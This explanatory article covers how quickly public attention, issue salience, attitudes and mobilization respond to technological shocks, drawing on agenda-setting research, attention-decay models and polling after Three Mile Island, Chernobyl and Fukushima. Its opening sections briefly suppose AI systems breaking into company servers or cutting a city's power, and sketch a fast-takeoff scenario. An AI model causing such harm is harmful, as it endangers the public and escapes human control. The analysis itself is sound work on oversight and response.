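# How quickly public opinion and mobilization respond to sudden technological shocks

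## What happens between an event and political pressure

A technological shock is a sudden, widely reported event that reveals what a technology can do or what harm it can cause. Examples include the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011 and the November 2022 release of the chatbot ChatGPT, which demonstrated a new ability without causing an accident. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that moves an issue up the agenda of the public and of officials. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the related term "warning shot" means an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could alert people to a greater danger.

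Some people expect a warning shot to make governments and AI developers (the companies that train the most capable models) take more care. Whether it would do so in time depends on how fast the public reacts, and different kinds of reaction take very different amounts of time. People can look up a news story in a minute, but organizing a march takes days or weeks, and a legislature may need years to pass a law.

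### From the event to a decision

It helps to lay the process out as a sequence:

1. Event: a reactor loses its cooling, or an AI system breaks into a company's servers.
2. Disclosure: outsiders learn of it. With an explosion this takes minutes. An incident inside a company's own computers can stay unknown until the company, a victim or an investigator publishes it.
3. Attention: how much people and the media look at, search for or report on the subject at a given time.
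4. Salience: how important people rank the issue against other issues.
5. Attitude change: a shift in what people think about the issue, for example whether they support or oppose nuclear power.
6. Mobilization: people act together, by protesting, boycotting, signing, striking or organizing.
7. Political pressure: officials or firms face costs or threats that give them a reason to change course.
8. Decision: a government or a firm does something different.

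A lag is the time between an event and a measured response to it. The choice of starting point matters for AI incidents because the public can't respond to an incident before hearing about it. If a company discloses an incident six weeks after it happens, any lag in public response measured from the incident includes those six weeks, however quickly people respond once they know.

Public attention, attitudes, priorities and mobilization can each change without the next one changing. In a hypothetical case, an AI system cuts off a city's electricity for a night. The next day, searches for the developer's name go up fortyfold. Two weeks later, a pollster finds that 65% of the country worries about AI, up from 45%. But when the pollster asks for the country's most important problem, 2% say AI and 40% say prices. Nobody marches or complains to a minister, and the system goes back into service.

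The order isn't fixed either, and real cases skip steps or return to earlier ones. In the same invented city, three hundred of the developer's engineers might threaten to resign, and the firm might withdraw the system by the weekend, before anyone has run a poll. A minister's speech can also raise attention again by sending people back to the news. The sequence is a way of laying out dates for comparison.

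Many Americans worry about AI, but few rank it as the country's biggest issue. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 52% of US adults said in June that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. When the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters that same month to pick the country's biggest issue from a list, 1% picked AI and another 3% made it their second choice.

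### How researchers measure each link

Attention is the best-recorded stage. Search engines and news archives provide daily or even hourly counts, so researchers can date a spike precisely. The reason for the spike is less clear, because a person who searches for "ChatGPT" may be alarmed or may just want to use it. Researchers can also measure attention with surveys, which are slower. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for instance, asked 1,320 people in June and July how much they had heard, read or seen about AI, with answers running from "a great deal" to "nothing at all". Surveys like this include people who never search for anything, but the answers depend on memory and can't show how attention changed from day to day.

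Salience is much harder to measure, and the figures depend heavily on the question. The traditional question is open-ended and asks people to name the most important problem facing the country today. The polling company Gallup uses it every month, and in its *Most Important Problem* series 31% of Americans named some economic problem in September 2026. About four weeks later Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, had registered voters rate a set of issues one by one, and 84% called the economy very important to their vote. The figures differ so much because a rating question lets people call every issue important, while the open question makes them choose. The gap is even wider for healthcare, which 68% of voters in the rating survey considered important to their vote and 4% in the Echelon poll chose as the biggest issue.

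There is a deeper trouble with the open question. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that it mixes up how much people care about an issue with how badly they think things are going. He wrote the two as a product. For one person and one issue, the size of an "important problem" is

b × |S − Q|^x

where b is the weight the person gives the issue, S is what the person wants, Q is what policy or events actually deliver, and the exponent x (usually 1 or 2) allows large gaps to count disproportionately. The person then names whichever issue has the highest score.

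A hypothetical example shows why this matters for timing. If x is 1, an issue's score is its weight times its gap. A voter gives the economy a weight of 0.5 and sees a gap of 4, for a score of 2.0. She gives AI a weight of 0.3 and sees a gap of 3, for a score of 0.9. An AI incident then widens the AI gap to 5, which raises its score to 1.5. She is much more troubled about AI than before, but her answer is still "the economy". Six months later, prices settle and the economic gap shrinks to 2, which lowers its score to 1.0. She then answers "AI", although nothing about AI has changed since the incident. A researcher who looked only at her answers would conclude that the incident took six months to affect her.

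Wlezien's data suggest that one problem can draw public attention away from another. In Gallup's polls from 1945 to 2000, mentions of foreign affairs, the economy and all other problems tended to move against one another, though which categories traded off differed between the earlier and later decades. From 1973 on, economic mentions rose when leading economic indicators weakened, and foreign-policy mentions rose when Americans' dislike of Russia grew. Similarly, the politics site Good Authority says a crisis such as a pandemic can make voters think less about immigration for a while, even though nothing about immigration has improved.

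Changing the wording helps only somewhat. Some pollsters ask for the most important "issue" instead of "problem", but Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the answers still mostly track how badly things are going, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, got noticeably more mentions of global warming and the environment with a new version of the question. So a 1% reading for AI is decent evidence that few people put it first, but weak evidence that few people care about it. A flat line after a shock also doesn't show that the shock failed to change how people see the issue.

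Attitude questions are simpler. The pollster asks whether people support or oppose something, or how it makes them feel, and has to repeat the same words each time. Pew's 2021 question on concern and excitement used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do, while every later version just says "artificial intelligence (AI)", which makes 2021 a shaky baseline.

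Researchers measure mobilization by counting protests, marchers, signatures, strikes or cancelled subscriptions. Protest counts usually come from news reports, police or organizers. Once reporters are interested in a subject, they cover small demonstrations that they would have ignored a month earlier, so part of an apparent rise in protest may be a rise in news coverage. This bias affects estimates of how quickly people mobilize.

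Pressure is mostly hard to observe directly, so researchers look for signs of it, such as hearings, lawsuits, lost customers or a threat at the ballot box. Polls can sometimes detect an electoral threat before anyone votes. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters dislike elected officials who support building data centers in their area and 8% like them. Decisions are easier to date, but they usually have several dates, as when a government announces a moratorium, later adopts it, and later still enforces it. The measured lag can be days if a study counts to the announcement and years if it counts to enforcement. A decision that follows a shock may also have been in progress before the shock occurred.

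### What different surveys can prove

The most common design is the repeated cross-section, in which a pollster asks a new sample the same question every month or year and compares the totals. This shows whether overall opinion has changed, but not which people changed their minds. If 52% are worried in both polls, nobody may have changed their mind, or a tenth of the country may have stopped worrying while another tenth started.

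A panel re-interviews the same people and can tell these cases apart. If the researchers interviewed them before the shock, each person serves as their own comparison. Panels have their own weaknesses: members drop out, and those who stay may start to follow a subject because somebody keeps asking them about it. A panel also can't separate the shock from everything else that happened between two interviews. (Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, but the totals that it publishes work like repeated cross-sections, since they compare whole samples and not individuals.)

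Sometimes an event happens while a survey is under way. Researchers can then estimate its effect by comparing people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after, most of whom had heard about it. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2019), in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, reviewed more than forty studies of this type and added their own example, using a survey under way in France when the magazine Charlie Hebdo was attacked on January 7, 2015. This is the best of the three designs for timing the first response because it compares people interviewed only days apart, but it rests on two assumptions that can both fail.

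One assumption is that the two groups differ only in whether they were surveyed before or after the event. The 2016 attack in Nice fell on Bastille Day, so a change in French opinion that week might be partly due to the national holiday. Within hours of an event, a government makes a statement and the opposition attacks it, so the survey measures responses to their dispute as well as to the event. Timing can also be deliberate. Muñoz and colleagues describe a newspaper that holds back a scandal until the day when it will do the most, or the least, damage. Similarly, a developer that discloses its own incident could pick a day when public attention is elsewhere.

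The other assumption, which often fails, is that the date of a person's interview is unrelated to how they would have answered anyway. In the European Social Survey, older people, people with less education and people without jobs tended to be interviewed early. In 18 of 21 countries, people whom interviewers had to contact more times tended to be interviewed later. A before-and-after comparison can therefore become a comparison of pensioners with office workers. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, a UCLA thesis, raises a similar problem with geography: if interviewers work through a country region by region, the people interviewed before and after the event may live in different places. Researchers can adjust for characteristics such as age and region, or use a rolling cross-section, which assigns interview dates at random. Even with that design, Muñoz and colleagues found some remaining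 differences.

Comparisons between parties need extra caution because a party's supporters can change. The partisan gap is the difference between supporters of rival parties on the same survey question. If a shock makes some people leave a party, the gap can widen even if nobody changes their view of the technology. One way to avoid this problem is to group people by something fixed before the shock, such as a past vote. Kiley and colleagues did this by tracking Donald Trump's approval among people with a validated vote for him in 2024. His approval in this group fell from 95% at the start of his term to 67%.

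Choosing how many days to compare also involves a trade-off. A window of three days on either side of the event excludes most other news, but it leaves few interviews and misses any effect that takes two weeks to build. Finding no change in the first three days is therefore poor evidence that opinion stayed the same. A wider window gives more interviews and can capture slower effects, but it includes more unrelated news. The method also depends on luck, because the survey must already be running and contain the right question. Surveys with long fieldwork periods are the most likely to be running when an event occurs. Pew Research Center reports that fieldwork for its Global Attitudes Survey can take more than eight weeks in some places.

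### Why polls months apart cannot date a change

Pew asked its question about concern and excitement on December 12–18, 2022, and found that 38% of respondents were more concerned than excited. It next asked on July 31–August 6, 2023, and found 52%. The two polls establish only that this share rose by 14 points within eight months. It may have jumped in a single week in March, risen steadily by less than half a point a week, or reached 60% and then fallen partway back. All three paths fit the polls equally well, but they imply quite different things about how fast the public reacts.

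More frequent polls would date a shift in opinion more precisely, though not always to the week. Pew's June 2026 sample of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so two polls of that size must differ by about 2.5 points before the change is distinguishable from chance. A 14-point jump in one week would be obvious, but a steady change could take nearly six weeks to show. Because sudden changes are easier to date than gradual ones, public opinion may seem to shift more abruptly than it does.

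### Why weeks matter for AI

For most technologies, a lag of a few months between a shock and a decision does limited damage, because the technology changes little in that time. That would not be true in a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within weeks or months instead of years. The most likely cause would be AI systems taking over the work of improving AI, though how long a takeoff would last is disputed. Suppose a warning shot comes at the start of a twelve-week takeoff. If disclosure takes two weeks, attitudes take three more to shift, organizers need four to organize mass protests and a government needs eight to act, the decision comes in week seventeen, about five weeks after the takeoff has ended. In a five-year takeoff, the same decision would come with most of the takeoff still ahead. This total is pessimistic, because the steps can overlap and some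 may not be needed. But it shows that the response time depends on how long each step takes and whether a decision can be reached without the slow ones.

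## How attention to an event rises and fades

Attention is usually the first public response to a shock, and it also weakens first. In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described what he called the "issue-attention cycle", which the political scientist Matthew Cahn places among the early models of how public attitudes relate to support for policy. Downs was writing about domestic problems in the United States, mainly pollution. He argued that public interest in such a problem tends to go through five stages:

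1. Pre-problem: the problem exists, and may already be at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups worry about it.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: a dramatic event brings the problem to public notice. People are alarmed, but also confident that society can solve it soon.
3. Realizing the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive, or would take something away from groups that benefit from the present arrangement.
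4. Gradual decline of interest: some people get discouraged, others get bored, and by then another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
5. Post-problem: the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, though usually more than it had at the start. Agencies and programs that the government set up in the second stage often carry on working.

Downs expected this cycle only for problems that most people don't suffer from themselves, that come from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that aren't exciting enough to hold an audience for long. An AI incident that directly harms few people fits this description better than a pandemic does.

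Later polling on the environment, Downs's own example, partly supported his account. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of polls and found that pollution had largely disappeared from people's answers about the country's biggest problems, while support for environmental protection had lasted. But Downs let the length of each stage vary from issue to issue, so his cycle is compatible with almost any timetable, and estimates of the timing have to come from other sources.

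### Why some events set off weeks of coverage

Most events never reach the second stage. In 2014, political communication researchers Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave introduced the term "media storm" for a sudden surge in news coverage that reaches a very high level and stays there for at least a week. According to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, even people who don't follow the news hear about the event during a storm. The researchers looked for storms in The New York Times and the Belgian newspaper De Standaard. Those in the Times lasted 16 days on average, and the public responded strongly in the cases where the researchers also checked Google searches.

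Coverage can change enormously while the underlying problem stays about the same. In the decade before 2014, the Times published just over 100 articles a year on police use of deadly force. It published 179 in August 2014 alone, after an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. Coverage later fell back to its old level, then reached 860 articles in June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd. Throughout this period, more than 1,000 people a year died in encounters with US police.

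*Catching Fire in the News* (2026), which Boydstun wrote with Jill Laufer, Dallas Card and Noah Smith, returns to the question of why so few events become media storms. They confirmed 75 storms and, for 43 of them, found a similar event that had not become one. Every storm in these pairs was strong on what they call heat, fuel and oxygen. Heat is how newsworthy the event is in itself, including whether there is video. Fuel is the existing public debate that the event connects to. Oxygen is free space in the news, plus amplification by politicians, activists and social media. Every event that failed to become a storm was weak on at least one of these. In June 2023, for instance, the loss of the Titan submersible with five people aboard set off a storm, but the sinking of a migrant boat off Greece a few days earlier, which killed hundreds, did not.

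Amplification can also be slow. A neighborhood-watch volunteer shot and killed Trayvon Martin, a Black 17-year-old, in Florida on February 26, 2012. Although nobody had hidden the death, most national media didn't report it until mid-March, more than two weeks later, after his family had hired a lawyer and word had spread on Facebook and Twitter.

This model is poorly suited to forecasting, because the researchers rated each event after establishing whether it had become a storm, and some of the "oxygen", such as politicians' statements, is partly a reaction to heavy coverage. The researchers themselves describe storms as largely unpredictable. The pairs do show fairly convincingly that seriousness alone isn't enough to cause a storm. An alarming AI incident could get only a day of coverage if a war started the same week. This would matter to legislators as well as to the public, because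 *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2017) found that a news story has a larger effect on attention in US congressional hearings when it appears during a storm.

### From coverage to salience

Heavy news coverage takes time to change which issues people rank highest. Researchers who study "agenda-setting", the influence of the news on which issues people consider important, have tried to measure the delay. They usually count the stories on an issue in each week or month before each poll in a series, then find which earlier period's coverage best matches the share of people naming the issue as the most important problem. The time between that period and the poll is called the "optimal lag".

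In 1981, James Winter and Chaim Eyal compared civil rights coverage on the front pages of The New York Times with public opinion in 27 Gallup polls from 1954 to 1976. The match was strongest for coverage four to six weeks before the poll, according to the literature review in *The optimal time-lag for media's third-level agenda-setting effect* (Yüksel, Koçak and Dingin, 2024). Some people surely changed their answer within days, because the lag marks where coverage and opinion lined up best across the whole series, not how long each person took to notice.

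The delay also depends on the medium. Wanta and Hu (1994), in *Time-Lag Differences in the Agenda-Setting Process*, compared answers to the question about the country's number one problem with coverage in five US media from one to 26 weeks earlier. According to Yüksel and colleagues, the answers in that study most closely matched network television coverage from one to two weeks earlier, newspaper coverage from three to four weeks earlier and news magazine coverage from eight weeks earlier. Television's effect was faster but wore off quickly, while newspapers had the stronger long-term effect.

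The lag between news coverage and public concern also depends on the issue, though the evidence for this is weaker. Winter, Eyal and Rogers, in *Issue-Specific Agenda-Setting*, compared the front page of the Toronto Star with four Canadian Gallup polls from 1977 and 1978. Concern about inflation best matched coverage from the month just before the poll, while the best match was five months earlier for unemployment and four months earlier for national unity. They had expected shorter lags. However, they calculated 18 correlations, each from only four polls, and with so few data points some near-perfect correlations will occur by chance. Michael Salwen's dissertation found that coverage of environmental issues had its greatest effect on their salience after eight to ten weeks of coverage.

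*Tracing the Time Lag in Agenda-Setting* (Stone and McCombs, 1981) reports the longest lag, two to six months for an average national topic. Stone and McCombs compared stories in Time and Newsweek with surveys of voters in Charlotte, North Carolina, and of 302 male sophomores at Syracuse University, and called the result tentative. The 1973 Middle East war was an exception in their data and is more relevant to sudden shocks than the average. It ranked second among the Syracuse students' issues only two weeks after it began. The news media had taken more than a year to put Watergate, the other leading issue in that survey, on the national agenda.

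For a sudden, heavily covered event, a lag of one to six weeks therefore seems like a reasonable but rough guess, and most of the numbers behind it predate social media. *Explicating the Time Factor in Media Agenda-Setting Research* (2026) criticizes current studies for relying on old guidelines about lags instead of testing them. There may also be no single lag at which media effects are clearly strongest. In *Temporal dynamics of media and communication processes* (2026), a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies, effects were somewhat weaker at longer lags, but the difference was not statistically significant.

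### A model of how attention fades

Interest in an event usually drops steeply at first and then much more slowly. Cristian Candia and colleagues proposed a formula for this pattern in 2019. They assumed that attention has two parts: "communicative memory", which people keep up by talking about something, and "cultural memory", which survives in records such as articles and books. Conversation dies away quickly, but some of it produces records, and those lose their audience slowly. If all the attention starts out as conversation, the total after a time t is

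S(t) = N/(p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p+r)t) + r e^(−qt)]

- S(t) is total attention at time t.
- N is attention at the start, when t is 0.
- p is the rate at which conversation is lost altogether.
- r is the rate at which conversation turns into records. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists communities* (2020) describes it as the rate at which a community takes things into its cultural memory.
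- q is the rate at which records lose attention.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718, so each term with a negative exponent shrinks by a fixed proportion per unit of time.

Suppose attention to an accident starts at N = 100, with invented weekly rates of p = 0.5, r = 0.05 and q = 0.02. Then p + r − q is 0.53 and p − q is 0.48. After four weeks, the first term in the brackets is 0.48 × e^(−2.2), or about 0.053, and the second is 0.05 × e^(−0.08), or about 0.046. Their sum, multiplied by 100/0.53, is about 19. After twelve weeks the first term is almost zero and attention is about 7.5, and after twenty-six weeks attention is about 5.6. Attention therefore falls by about 81 points in the first month but only about two between the third month and the sixth. Without any records (r = 0), attention would be about 0.25 after twelve weeks.

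Candia and colleagues fitted the model to citations of physics papers and US patents and to online attention to songs, films and athletes' biographies, not to disasters, and they measured time in years. By their estimates, communicative memory lasts about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 for biographies. For songs, films and biographies, they compared the current popularity of older and newer items rather than following the same items over time. Another reason for caution in applying the formula to accidents is that it has a single burst of attention at the start, whereas the inquiries, trials and anniversaries that follow a real accident can each start people talking again.

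*A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (Igarashi, Okada and colleagues, 2022) examines sudden events, using daily page views on English Wikipedia for 300 days after earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people. In its model, the slow part of the decay follows a power law, t^(−α), instead of a second exponential. This fitted air accidents a little better than the two-exponential form (a median R² of 0.85 against 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect fit), while for mass murders the two fitted almost equally well. The shape that Candia and colleagues proposed therefore seems to carry over quite well to disasters, although the rates differ. The fast part of the page views shrank by about a third per day, roughly five times as fast as in the invented example. In all five categories, the slow part became the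 larger one 10 or 11 days after the peak.

News coverage and social media posts take slightly longer to reach that point. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) averaged mentions of 2,362 public figures after their deaths. The burst of extra attention dropped below the person's lasting baseline after 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter.

These figures describe events that drew attention quickly. Igarashi and colleagues excluded any event whose page views peaked five or more days after it happened or never reached 1,000 in a day. They would have excluded a case like Trayvon Martin's, or an AI incident that a company disclosed weeks late. A fall in page views also doesn't show whether people have stopped caring or have already read the article.

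### Whether attention now moves faster

Attention seems to have sped up in several areas. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) examined several decades of popular content and found that topics now rise more steeply and hold public attention for shorter periods. On Twitter, for example, a hashtag that reached the daily top 50 stayed there for 17.5 hours on average in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. The paper explains this with a model in which topics compete for limited attention. As people produce and consume more content, they exhaust each topic sooner and move on to the next.

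This probably shortens the initial burst after an accident. It's less clear whether it affects the slow part of the curve, since a hashtag can leave the top 50 while people keep reading and talking about its subject. A faster rise also helps anyone trying to raise an alarm, because more people hear about the event in the first few days.

### Acting after attention has faded

Organizers and officials who need months to act will do most of their work after the burst of attention is over. Even at the slow rates in the invented example, attention is down to about a fifth of its starting level for a march four weeks after the accident, and about a twentieth for a bill six months after it. If the agenda-setting lags are right, salience may still be near its highest at four weeks, so a fall in searches doesn't mean that the public has lost interest. By six months the public may well have lost interest,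 so officials and companies that would rather do nothing can often wait until then.

One way around this is to use the first weeks to set up something that doesn't depend on continued interest, such as a membership list, an official inquiry with a deadline, or a new agency of the kind Downs expected to outlast public enthusiasm. An inquiry also creates records and later news. In the formula, raising r from 0.05 to 0.1 increases attention at week twelve from 7.5 to 13.6.

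Another approach is to prepare for the next event. When police killed George Floyd, activists could organize marches within hours partly because the networks they had built after Michael Brown's death six years earlier still existed. This approach depends on a second event happening in time to be useful, which is a much safer assumption about police violence than about a fast takeoff.

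## How nuclear accidents changed attitudes to nuclear power

Attitudes can stay changed after attention fades, and polls on nuclear power are among the longest records of how often this happens. Pollsters were already asking about nuclear power before each of its three best-known accidents: the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986, and the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan after March 11, 2011. Opposition usually rose within weeks and partly fell back over the next year, but the rise ranged from almost nothing in some countries to more than 30 percentage points in others.

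### Three Mile Island

The polling firm Harris regularly asked Americans whether they favored or opposed building more nuclear plants. According to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, which reviews more than forty polls, supporters led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by one point shortly after it. The lead grew back to 19 points by August, then disappeared in the autumn, around the time an official commission published its report on the accident. By January 1980, nine months after the accident, the lead was 12 points, so a little over half of the initial loss remained. Opposition was about seven points higher than before the accident.

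Answers about safety hardly changed. In the week after the accident, 67% of Americans told Harris that nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe, up from 64% the previous October. The share answering "not so safe" rose by two points.

Most of the 15-point rise in opposition that Gallup recorded between 1976 and 1979 probably happened before the accident at Three Mile Island, although its polls seem to show a much larger effect. Gallup found that 45% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area in June 1976 and 60% did in early April 1979, about a week after the accident. But Harris had already found 56% opposed to a local plant in October 1978, and the answers had barely changed when CBS News and The New York Times repeated that question shortly after the accident.

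The wording of poll questions also affected the results more than the accident did. Resources for the Future compared twelve questions that linked new plants to safety, and found that opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much reassurance the question contained.

The reaction may have been mild partly because people could draw opposite conclusions from the accident. Those who already liked nuclear power were encouraged that nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while opponents thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. In a Cambridge Reports poll described in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said it had not affected their opinion. Only 23% wanted to close all the plants.

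The accident also had mixed effects on public opinion abroad. Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports sizable increases in opposition to nuclear power in Canada and Sweden but very little change in Japan and West Germany. In France, 97% of people had heard of the accident and 76% regarded it as serious or catastrophic. Yet French opposition to nuclear power, which had been falling since 1977, seems to have kept falling.

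The longer-term effect on American opinion is hard to establish. The sociologist Eugene Rosa reviewed three decades of US polls with Riley Dunlap in 1994. He later wrote in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that a vast majority supported nuclear power before Three Mile Island, that the public became ambivalent afterwards, and that Chernobyl produced lasting majority opposition. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that Rosa found, from 26 years of polls, that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, largely in step with the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect.

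Ann Bisconti, a pollster with long-standing ties to the nuclear industry, offers a third explanation. In *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2021), she argued that support for new plants took three years to drop after Three Mile Island, and that it dropped because the energy crisis had ended by 1982. She overlooks the sharp dip in the Harris polls in spring 1979. But she and Rosa agree that much of the decline came gradually between the two accidents, while several other things were also changing.

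### Chernobyl

Chernobyl released far more radiation, and opposition rose in every Western country with polls on nuclear power. Hohenemser and Renn, in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, compared polls in 11 countries from just before the accident, just after it and 1987. Opposition initially rose by about 30 points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, by 12 points in France and by six in the United States. By 1987 it had fallen substantially but was still above its old level everywhere, and almost half of the increase remained. In Yugoslavia, for example, opposition rose from 42% to 78% within three months and was still 24 points above where it started a year after the accident.

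British polls best show how quickly opinion changed after Chernobyl, because one took place shortly before the accident and another shortly after. Renn reports in *Public responses to Chernobyl* that the share of Britons who wanted either to build no more nuclear stations or to close the existing ones rose from 53% in March 1986 to 75% in May. In West Germany opposition rose by a similar amount, from 46% to 69%, but the earlier poll dates from 1982, so some of the increase may have come before Chernobyl.

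American opinion shifted less, though by some measures enough to put opponents of nuclear power ahead. HuffPost reports that 62% opposed building more plants, the first time a majority had done so. Opposition to a local plant reached 73% in Gallup's June 1986 poll.

A Dutch panel study suggests that a single follow-up poll can mislead about how long an accident affects public opinion. Verplanken (1989), in *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl*, questioned the same people two months before the accident and then one, six and 19 months after it. Their attitudes were more negative after one month and had partly recovered after six, but after 19 months, at the end of 1987, they were more antinuclear than at any earlier point.

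The panel also casts doubt on the common shortcut of asking people after an event whether it changed their minds. The attitude changes that the Dutch respondents reported were only weakly related to the changes in their actual answers.

### Fukushima

Even in Japan, where the accident happened, opinion moved slowly at first. In polls by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, 7% of Japanese people wanted to abolish nuclear power in 2007, and 11% did in April 2011, a month after the meltdowns. A large shift appeared only in later polls. In May 2011, the polling company Ipsos found that 62% of people across 24 countries opposed nuclear power, but this poll doesn't show how much of that opposition was new.

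An earlier study used a survey from the weeks after the Fukushima accident, in which people in 42 countries recalled their previous opinion of nuclear power. To measure the change directly, Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, collected polls carried out before and after 2011. They found that people in the recall survey had overestimated how much their opinions had changed.

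To combine polls from different countries, they calculated an acceptance score:

acceptance = % in favor / (% in favor + % opposed)

The score excludes people who don't know. If 50% are in favor and 40% opposed, it is 0.56, and if those shares are swapped, it is 0.44. The median fall was 0.11 after Three Mile Island (11 countries), 0.33 after Chernobyl (17 countries) and 0.17 after Fukushima (32 countries, not including Japan). These figures are good for comparing the accidents but not for timing the response, because the database has only one score per country per year. Where there were several polls in a year, it uses the one most favorable to nuclear power.

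In the United States, the largest recorded drop in support for nuclear power after Fukushima came between 2015 and 2016, too late for the accident to be the obvious cause. HuffPost cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 38% said the accident made them less likely to support new plants and 57% said it had no effect. Support for using nuclear power fell somewhat by September 2011, but supporters still outnumbered opponents by nearly two to one. According to Common Dreams (2016), Gallup then found 51% in favor in 2015 and 44% in 2016, when a majority opposed nuclear power for the first time since Gallup began asking the question in 1994. Support among Republicans fell by 15 points in that year. Gallup attributed the drop to cheap oil and gas, which it said had made nuclear power seem less necessary. Comparing only Gallup's 2010 figure of 62% with its 2016 figure could easily lead someone to blame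 Fukushima for the whole 18-point fall.

### A German panel that was already under way

The best evidence on the first weeks comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews about 20,000 people a year, mostly between January and June. The 2011 accident happened partway through that year's interviews. *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,089 people who took part in both 2010 and 2011. About half gave their 2011 interview before March 11, and the rest on or after that day.

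The researchers looked at the share of people who were "very concerned" about environmental protection. In simplified form, their estimate of the accident's effect is

effect = (A₂₀₁₁ − A₂₀₁₀) − (B₂₀₁₁ − B₂₀₁₀)

where A is the share among people whose 2011 interview came after the accident began, and B is the share among people whose interview came before it. Suppose that concern in group A went from 30% to 37% and in group B from 28% to 29%. The effect would then be 7 − 1 = 6 points. Subtracting group B's change takes out anything that affected both groups, and using each group's own answers from 2010 takes out lasting differences between early and late interviewees.

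The accident raised concern by six to seven points, or about a fifth. Concern jumped immediately and started to decline after about six weeks. Worries about jobs, health, crime and the economy didn't change, and there was no similar jump on the same dates in 2010 or 2012, so the season or a general change in mood is unlikely to explain the increase.

People's well-being hardly changed. Life satisfaction and the share of people who often felt happy stayed flat. The share who often felt sad rose by about four points, and the share who described themselves as very risk-averse rose by 1.7 points. Life satisfaction didn't fall in Britain or Switzerland either. A distant accident can apparently make people worry about a particular danger without making them less satisfied with their lives.

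Concern dropped by another eight to nine points after May 30, when the government announced a permanent nuclear phase-out, and in 2012 it was no higher than before the accident. Goebel and colleagues think the announcement caused at least part of this drop, based on a comparison with Chernobyl. In 1986, concern in the same panel rose by 10 to 12 points but did not drop similarly about 80 days later, and it was still four to ten points above its old level in the years up to 1989. Coverage in a leading German newspaper faded at almost the same rate after both accidents, so fading news alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

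The comparison isn't perfect, because fallout from Chernobyl reached German farms and gardens, which could have kept people worried for years whatever the government did. Goebel and colleagues also can't fully separate the effect of the Fukushima accident from that of the first official response, since the government ordered a temporary shutdown of the oldest reactors on March 14, three days after the accident.

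The panel's questions were about the environment rather than nuclear power, so they measure attitudes to the technology only indirectly. Infratest polls found that 62% of Germans favored a complete phase-out of nuclear power in August 2010 and 71% did on March 14, 2011. Part of that rise may have come before Fukushima, because the government extended the life of the country's reactors in September 2010, a decision that appears to have been unpopular.

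Some changes in behavior outlasted the concern. Among German consumers who switched electricity supplier, 37% chose a renewable tariff before Fukushima, 74% immediately afterwards and 64% a year later.

### Why some countries reacted more than others

After Chernobyl, opposition to nuclear power tended to rise more in countries where people received more radiation. Hohenemser and Renn compared several countries and found a correlation of 0.82 between the rise in opposition and the average dose that residents would receive over 50 years. A year later, the correlation was still 0.79. They concluded that most people had judged the danger fairly accurately. However, people can't sense radiation, and governments in badly affected countries did more to warn and protect the public, so people may have been responding to the warnings as much as to the fallout.

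Mehic (2023, *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*) found that resistance to nuclear energy rose in the areas of Sweden with more fallout, and that people who followed local media closely accounted for the change. This suggests that news was an important part of how attitudes changed.

Distance from an accident by itself seems to matter much less. Bauer and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a country's distance from Fukushima and its change in opinion once they left out Japan. In Germany, 5,000 miles from Fukushima, distance from a domestic reactor mattered more. Concern rose most among people who lived 50 to 80 kilometers from a plant, while people within 50 kilometers reacted no more than average. People who choose to live very close to a reactor may be less afraid of it to begin with.

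Prior opinions probably explain why the effects lasted longer in some countries. Based on research into Three Mile Island, Hohenemser and Renn describe three reactions to an accident:

- Undecided people become opponents and stay that way.
- Supporters waver, and some return to their old view if the accident doesn't affect them personally.
- Opponents become surer of what they already thought.

A country with many undecided people should then see a large and lasting rise in opposition, while in one with settled opinions, more of the rise should fade. The Chernobyl polls broadly fit this pattern. Greece received less fallout than West Germany, but as many as 30% of Greeks had no opinion on nuclear power before the accident, and opposition there rose more than almost anywhere else. In Finland, where few people were undecided, opposition also rose sharply but then fell considerably.

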